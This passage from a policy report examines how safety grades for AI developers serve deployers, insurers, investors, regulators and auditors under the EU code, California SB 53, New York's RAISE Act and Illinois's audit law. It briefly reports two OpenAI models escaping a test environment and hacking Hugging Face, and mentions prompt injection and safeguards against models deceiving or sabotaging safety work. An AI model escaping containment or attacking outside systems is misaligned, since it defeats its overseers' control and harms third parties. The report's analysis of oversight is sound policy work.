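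The pillars let a deployer match its precautions to a particular weakness. One security test checks for prompt injection, in which someone writes an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. If a model does badly on this test, Reavis suggests that the deployer screen inputs more strictly. The deployer could have people check the answers of a model that often states falsehoods, and limit where employees use one that leaks personal data. Security teams can also read transcripts of the successful attacks, which are much more informative than a letter grade.

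A second version of RiskRubric addresses how far to trust the grades. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* describes ratings from several independent evaluators and a separate confidence score. The Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) extends the system to AI agents and adds a pillar for "Excessive Agency".

Test results are more direct evidence about the model a deployer is buying today, but they apply to one version under test conditions. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises a report in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material. This raises scores without making the models more reliable. A model can also do well on a benchmark and still misread instructions in real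 use.

Grades for practices matter more over a long contract. A deployer that signs for three years will probably use several versions of the model, most of which don't exist yet. It can't test future versions, but it can find out whether the developer usually gives testers enough time and tells customers about faults.

### What can a deployer require by contract?

Deployers have a strong reason to check before they buy, because they may recover very little if they later suffer a loss. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. A deployer that paid $30,000 over that period could therefore recover at most $30,000 of a $200,000 loss. The main exception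 is for intellectual property claims, which several large developers protect customers against.

Even large deployers often accept developers' terms, because only a few companies sell the most capable models. A small business is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to change its testing schedule. Governments have more buying power, although the UK dropped its plan to make suppliers complete a self-assessment.

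A deployer may have more success asking for information, such as a confidential copy of the testers' report, notice before the developer replaces a model, and prompt warning of incidents. It should probably require these in the contract instead of a published grade. If a contract had required OpenAI to keep a C+ on the AI Safety Index, OpenAI would have breached it in July 2026 after its score fell by 0.03 points.

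### Do fuller reports lead to better choices?

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested how people choose models when they get more information about risk. They had examined 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had risk sections copied from other cards. Their tool, RiskRAG, uses AI to draft a report from the cards of similar models and records of real incidents. The report links each risk to particular uses, ranks the risks by priority and suggests ways to reduce them.

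In the first study, 50 AI developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. Each worked with a RiskRAG report for one model and the risk sections of an ordinary model card for another, then rated both from 1 to 5.

| Statement | RiskRAG report | Model card | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a wide range of risks | 4.46 | 3.40 | Yes |
| Offers clear ways to reduce risks | 4.08 | 3.08 | Yes |
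| Is easy to understand | 4.17 | 3.75 | No |
| Is relevant to the task | 4.27 | 4.04 | No |

Overall, 74% preferred the RiskRAG report. The participants were all men living in the US, so other buyers might respond differently.

The final study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals choose between two models for a media company, before and after reading a report. With RiskRAG, developers and designers identified more risks and explained their choices better. Media professionals also did somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations and agreed closely (kappas from 0.78 to 0.82). The preference for RiskRAG was weaker than in the first study, with 58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals preferring it.

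After reading the reports, developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants had also just read about a real failure, such as a transcription model that invented violent language, which may explain part of the drop. Less confidence could be a good result if it leads a deployer to run its own test.

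Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models with similar strengths and risks, so neither choice was clearly right. The study therefore shows that people reasoned more carefully, but not that they chose safer models. It compared fuller reports with thinner ones, rather than graded scales with yes-or-no answers, so it gives some support for publishing the detail behind a grade but doesn't show that the grade itself helps.

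### What do buyers do with suppliers' answers?

Some of the best evidence on real buyers comes from US local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies unconnected to the research organisation GovAI, asks suppliers to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions about their AI systems. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 suppliers and public officials and scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-level scale.

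Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top mark. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data. More than half of the FactSheets (21) included no performance results, and 18 of those listed a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a city can learn very little from that figure unless it knows what the test contained.

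The coalition mainly checks whether FactSheets are complete, which amounts to a yes-or-no test that a supplier can pass with slogans. The three-level scores distinguish slogans from useful answers, but the researchers produced them for their study, so we don't know whether they would have changed what any agency bought. Agencies often rely instead on general certificates, such as SOC 2 or ISO, which don't cover a model's bias or its suitability for a particular job.

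Suppliers had understandable reasons to be vague. Many expected competitors to obtain their answers through public records laws. Others had built their products on another company's model and couldn't find out how that company had trained it. A city buying such a product needs evidence about both companies, and public scores of the large developers could provide some of it.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and adding audits, trial projects or tests before relying on a system. For example, one supplier wrote that it handled bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could ask who does the reviews, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the system. A low grade for a vague answer would at least help the agency decide where to start asking.

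There is less evidence about private companies. EMARKETER's *Most B2B buyers are evaluating AI products without formal steering committees* cites a July 2025 survey in which 28% of business buyers had a review board or steering committee assess AI products. These committees could have used grades, but the survey figure doesn't show that any did. ReversingLabs reports a claim that Fortune 100 companies already use RiskRubric's data to challenge their developers' choice of models, but the claim includes no names or numbers.

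### Can insurers put a price on a grade?

If grades predict losses, insurers could use them to charge safer deployers less. But CSIS reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. One reason is that they can't tell which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers describe exist.

A few insurers look at risk-management practices. Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance before it offers cover, and the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, says some insurers examine a client's AI systems and governance in something like a technical audit. Munich Re relies on test results instead. It agrees with the customer on a target for a model's accuracy or error rate, and pays out if the model does worse.

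None of these examples involves an insurer setting a premium from a published safety grade. To do that, an insurer would need to know how much more often amber suppliers cause losses than green ones, a figure the worked example assumed. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports no known public demonstration that connects any observable sign of AI risk to the frequency and size of losses, and then to a price. Insurers could start to build that evidence by recording customers' grades now and comparing them with later claims.

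### What should companies tell investors?

Investors want to know how AI could affect a company's finances, which may have little to do with whether a model suits a particular use. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that the non-profit Partnership on AI published in July, suggests what companies should tell investors. It applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and is meant to help them apply existing reporting standards, not to create a new one.

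The draft has four parts:

- Governance covers how the board oversees AI and which executives are accountable for it.
- Strategy covers how AI affects the company's business and finances, and its effects on people and the environment.
- Management of impacts, risks and opportunities covers how the company finds and handles them, including who carries out audits and how often.
- Metrics and targets cover how the company measures its progress.

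Most of the recommendations are open questions, such as what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI, and none has a grade or pass mark. Partnership on AI thinks that metrics for AI risk are at an early stage and that many of the risks are unsuited to numerical measurement, though it says decision-makers often find numbers useful when they come with context.

Companies include information they judge material, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision. This should keep reports short, but it makes omissions harder to score. A company might not mention outside testing because it did none, or because it judged the details immaterial to investors. A scorer who treated every omission as a failure would penalise companies for following the draft's advice.

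Partnership on AI lists financial filings as a primary source for investors but as having limited use for business customers, who rely more on model cards. Scores based on model cards could therefore help a bank choose between Alder's model and Birch's. An investor in either company would also need to know how much of its revenue depends on the model and who pays if it fails.

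## How do reviewers and regulators use grades, and how do developers respond?

Deployers and investors can act on a grade without accusing a developer of anything, but a regulator has to decide whether the developer broke a rule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and laws in California, New York and Illinois now cover how developers of the most capable models manage severe risks. None of the four involves grading developers. The main difference between them is whether anyone may judge how good a developer's risk practices are, or may only check that it published a safety framework and followed it.

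### Why a legal finding is yes or no

Many duties in these rules are matters of degree. Under the EU code, for example, outside evaluators should have adequate time with a model. A grader could put Alder's three days near the bottom of a scale and Birch's six weeks near the top. But before fining Alder, a regulator has to conclude that three days was inadequate and so broke the rule, and a score of 30% compliance wouldn't settle that.

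Degree matters again when the authorities set the penalty, because in all three states the size of a fine depends on the severity of the violation. Similarly, a driver either broke the speed limit or didn't, but the fine is often larger for breaking it by 40 miles an hour than by 5. A graded assessment can help a regulator judge how far a developer fell short, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

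### What the four sets of rules require

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rules | What developers produce | Who judges | What they judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A framework and a report on each model, both for the regulator | The EU's AI Office | Quality, and whether the developer followed its framework | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A public framework and a public report with each model | Attorney General, through the courts | Existence, and whether the developer followed its framework | In force since January 2026 |
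| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | Attorney General, through the courts | The same, plus the level of detail | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, plus a yearly audit | An independent auditor, then the Attorney General | The same as California, plus internal controls | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but developers must obey the AI Act, the law behind it. METR's comparison of the four sets of rules lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the safety chapter. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show in some other adequate way that it complies with the Act. The EU's safety rules generally apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The state laws' threshold is 10²⁶, and most of their duties apply only to developers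 with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The EU code goes furthest in testing quality. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must define measurable levels of risk, justify which ones they will accept, and leave a safety margin for dangers their tests might miss. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. At least once a year, they must review whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. A developer could therefore follow a weak framework fully and still fail to comply. The European Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework.

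Officials still need something they can check. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It gives a detailed checklist for the duty to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. It offers priorities but no checklist for the duties to provide appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. It concentrates on allocating responsibilities because that duty most needed clarifying, but that duty is probably also the easiest to turn into a checklist. An inspector can more easily confirm that a company has named a risk owner than that its staff feel free to object to a release.

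The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

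California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), tests much less. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including outside testing and the security of model weights. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek.

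As a result, Alder would comply if it promised its testers three days and gave them three, while Birch would break the law if it promised 30 business days and gave 28, even though Birch's testing was far better. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, as saying the law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

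California could still require more detailed frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) include the frameworks' level of detail among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. In their view, one purpose of the law is to produce evidence for later policies, and a framework that describes almost nothing would provide very little.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. xAI's single sentence about having appropriate security standards, which earned it 0% from SaferAI, might satisfy California's law but not New York's. However, "in detail" applies only to the description, so a developer could comply by describing poor security at length.

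Congress could override the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would set aside state rules on developing AI models for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it.

### When is a generous self-grade a false statement?

All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. California's legislators added this exemption while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

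Suppose outside experts spent three days testing Alder's model for biological risks, and Alder announced that they had tested it "thoroughly." Alder could argue that this was its honest opinion. If Alder had claimed that the testing took six weeks, the Attorney General would only need the contract to show that the claim was false. The ban therefore seems easier to enforce against false factual claims than against inflated grades.

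A public rubric could narrow that gap. If its anchor for a green required at least 20 business days of testing, and Alder advertised a green, Alder would in effect be claiming at least that much testing. No court has decided a case like this, but the example suggests another reason to write anchors in terms that someone can prove or disprove.

### What will Illinois's auditors check?

The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, a standard that allows for minor lapses. The auditor also explains any material deviations and recommends improvements.

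METR describes this as a procedural audit. The auditor checks whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. A successful audit would raise the assurance level of the developer's claims without improving its practices.

The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does include one judgement of quality. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. An auditor could report, for example, that a head of safety has never managed to delay a release. The law sets no scale for this assessment, so two auditors might describe similar companies in different terms. Shared anchors would make their reports easier to compare.

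Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the results. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants did under the system that failed in Gujarat.

Outside scorers should still gain a lot from these audits. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. SaferAI's scorers had to rely on developers' promises, but from 2028 they should be able to read an auditor's account of whether developers kept them.

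### What do outside reviewers do with grades?

Reviewers use grades to find gaps that a yes-or-no answer would miss. OpenAI would pass an indicator on whether it has a Safety Advisory Group, but in its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommends removing the ability of OpenAI's leaders to override that group. The Institute also found that Google DeepMind hasn't made clear which internal body, if any, can stop a release without its executives' agreement, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed risk threshold to a decision about release. The index's review panel found these problems because grading required its members to judge how well each arrangement would work. Companies can learn what to fix from the panel's written comments, but not from a letter grade alone.

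Reviewers also compare developers with their peers, as SaferAI does with its peer ceiling. These comparisons may become useful to regulators too. The EU code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate the industry's agreed best practices. A regulator arguing that a developer has fallen behind could start with a table of what other developers already do.

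Grades can help reviewers track revisions, provided that the criteria stay the same. The Institute keeps its indicators largely stable for this reason. A yes-or-no indicator for "has a policy on pausing development" would stay at yes if a developer changed "we will pause" to "we may pause if our competitors do". A graded indicator should fall, and a reviewer can then look for the sentence that changed. The state laws will help, because a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

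Finally, grades could help inspectors decide where to spend their time. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They can't examine every claim by every developer. If they had both a grade and an assurance level for each claim, they could respond to different cases in different ways:

- If a developer has a low grade because it published nothing, a request for documents may be enough.
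- If a developer rates its own security as green and nobody has checked, an inspection is worth the effort, because a false claim could do a lot of damage.
- If an auditor has already confirmed a red, the inspectors can skip the inspection and order the developer to improve.

This is a suggestion, and there is no public evidence that the AI Office uses grades this way. This use of grades would also need some random checks, or developers could avoid inspections by writing well.

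An inspector who relies on grades based on disclosures won't learn about something that nobody disclosed. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post. The European Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and companies that build on a developer's models.

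### More disclosure, weaker promises

The best-measured response to scoring is that developers disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted 19 developers for its May 2024 edition. The 14 that took part disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They did so in reports prepared for the Index, so the increase is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some might have published part of this information anyway, and the Index team had no comparison group of developers that it didn't contact.

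We can learn little about grading in particular from this result, because all the indicators were yes-or-no. The result also concerns only disclosure, and a developer that reveals how it tested its model hasn't necessarily tested it any better. Fewer companies prepared their own reports for the next edition, so the effect may fade.

The evidence that letter grades influence companies is weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now complete it, compared with hardly any interest at first. But Tegmark has a stake in the index's success, and completing the survey counts in a company's favour. The evidence would be more convincing if a company named a practice it had improved because of its grade.

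Some companies dispute the criteria instead. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers can decide how to adapt a model and which controls to add. Its objection is reasonable for criteria that give credit only for controls the developer runs itself. It is less convincing as a defence of Mistral's F for risk assessment, since a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. Testing matters more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw the weights after release.

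Other companies have responded to rules by trying to change them. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the hack had fallen outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. This may be partly because legislators had narrowed several of the law's categories of serious incident to cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

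SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have both recorded developers weakening their commitments despite being scored. The Index reports that the top four companies weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Index's panel wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Neither has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. There is a serious argument for such conditions, because a pause by one company might hand the lead to a less careful one. But they also make each company's promise depend on its rivals, so outsiders can no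 longer hold one company to it on its own.

Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01 in the edition that criticised it for weakening its pledge. The overall score is an average across six categories, so it can stay almost the same when a company abandons an important promise. A company that cares mainly about its overall grade would therefore have little reason to keep such a promise.

### Do fines reward vague promises?

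A developer that can face a fine for breaking its own framework might protect itself by promising very little. Suppose it is choosing between three ways to describe outside testing:

| Promise | What would break it | Likely effect on a graded score |
|---|---|---|
| "We may consider outside testing" | Almost nothing | Low |
| "We will arrange appropriate outside testing" | No testing, or testing that nobody could call appropriate | Middling |
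| "Outside testers will have at least 20 business days before each release" | Any release with less time | High |

A cautious lawyer would recommend the top row, but a developer that wanted a good grade from SaferAI would choose the bottom row, so legal caution and the incentive to score well conflict, at least in principle.

However, the state fines may be too small to matter much. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before them. Suppose a developer thinks that it has a 20% chance of breaking a specific promise, and that the Attorney General would win the largest possible fine in half of such cases. The expected cost is

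0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

That is at most 0.02% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough for the rule to apply. Bad publicity from a court case would probably cost more. In the EU, a company with yearly revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and vague promises offer less protection there because the AI Office can find the framework itself inadequate.

Vague wording can also lead to disputes over compliance, as it did for OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work if the model poses a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that level. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing it without the safeguards. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and replied that the safeguards were necessary only if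 a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown. But Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If it brought a case, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke its framework, and the framework's ambiguity might well help the company. But OpenAI would have been safer if the framework had plainly limited the safeguards to models that combine both dangers, because the Midas Project would then have had much less to complain about.

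Fines may therefore push developers towards precise but narrow promises as well as vague ones. A graded rubric won't correct this if it rewards precision alone. A scorer should give more credit for a firm promise that covers every dangerous model than for an equally firm one that covers one rare combination.

The record so far doesn't settle whether fines make developers say less. As the deadlines in the US and EU approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute, although some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear lines of authority. The fuller frameworks are evidence against the idea, while weaker pledges to pause are evidence for it, though competition could explain those pledges just as well. Researchers could learn more by comparing the wording of frameworks before and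 after January 2026, using developers too small for SB 53's framework rules as a comparison group.

### Writing to the rubric

Rewarding specific promises creates a different problem, because developers can learn to write what scorers want to read. This did little harm when IBM copied the format of the Transparency Index's examples, because the Index measures disclosure. But SaferAI's rubric is supposed to measure risk management, and a developer might greatly improve its score within a day by asking its own AI model to draft a framework that covers all 65 checklists. The framework would be useful if the developer then followed it, but the scorers couldn't tell whether it did.

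Scorers could respond by changing the criteria regularly, but then nobody could compare one year's scores with the next, as happened with the Transparency Index in 2025. They could also keep the criteria secret, but then developers wouldn't know what to improve and would find it hard to challenge a mistake. Secret criteria would be unacceptable in law, because it is unfair to fine a company for breaking a rule it had no chance to read.

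A better compromise might be to publish all the criteria but keep secret which ones will count. Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria and the scorer draws 30 at random after developers have submitted their documents. A developer that prepared good answers for only 30 criteria would expect to meet 9 of those drawn and score 30%. If it had known the 30 in advance, it could have scored 100%. To be sure of a high score, it would have to prepare for nearly all of them.

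The drawback is that luck affects scores more. A developer that meets 60 of the 100 criteria could easily score 53% or 67%, depending on which criteria are drawn. This matters less if the scorer uses the results to choose what to investigate than if it publishes a ranking. To allow comparison over time, the scorer could also grade every developer on the same core criteria each year and draw the rest.

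None of these methods stops a developer from describing practices it doesn't follow. Surprise checks on the evidence work better. In Gujarat, the pollution limits weren't secret, but the auditors never knew which of their readings engineers would repeat.

### Could anyone measure the effect of grading?

Nobody has yet separated the effect of grades from the effects of publicity, new laws and competition. Randomising companies would be difficult, because there are only about a dozen leading developers and they watch one another closely, but researchers could randomise the criteria instead. SaferAI could send each company the full grades and the reasons for them on a random half of its criteria, and only "met" or "not met" on the rest. A year later, scorers who didn't know which criteria had received full grades could assess where the company had improved more.

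A company that rewrites its framework might fix everything at once, so some of the effect would spill over from one half to the other and make the difference between them look smaller than it was. The experiment would also measure only changes in what companies wrote, unless auditors then checked what the companies did.
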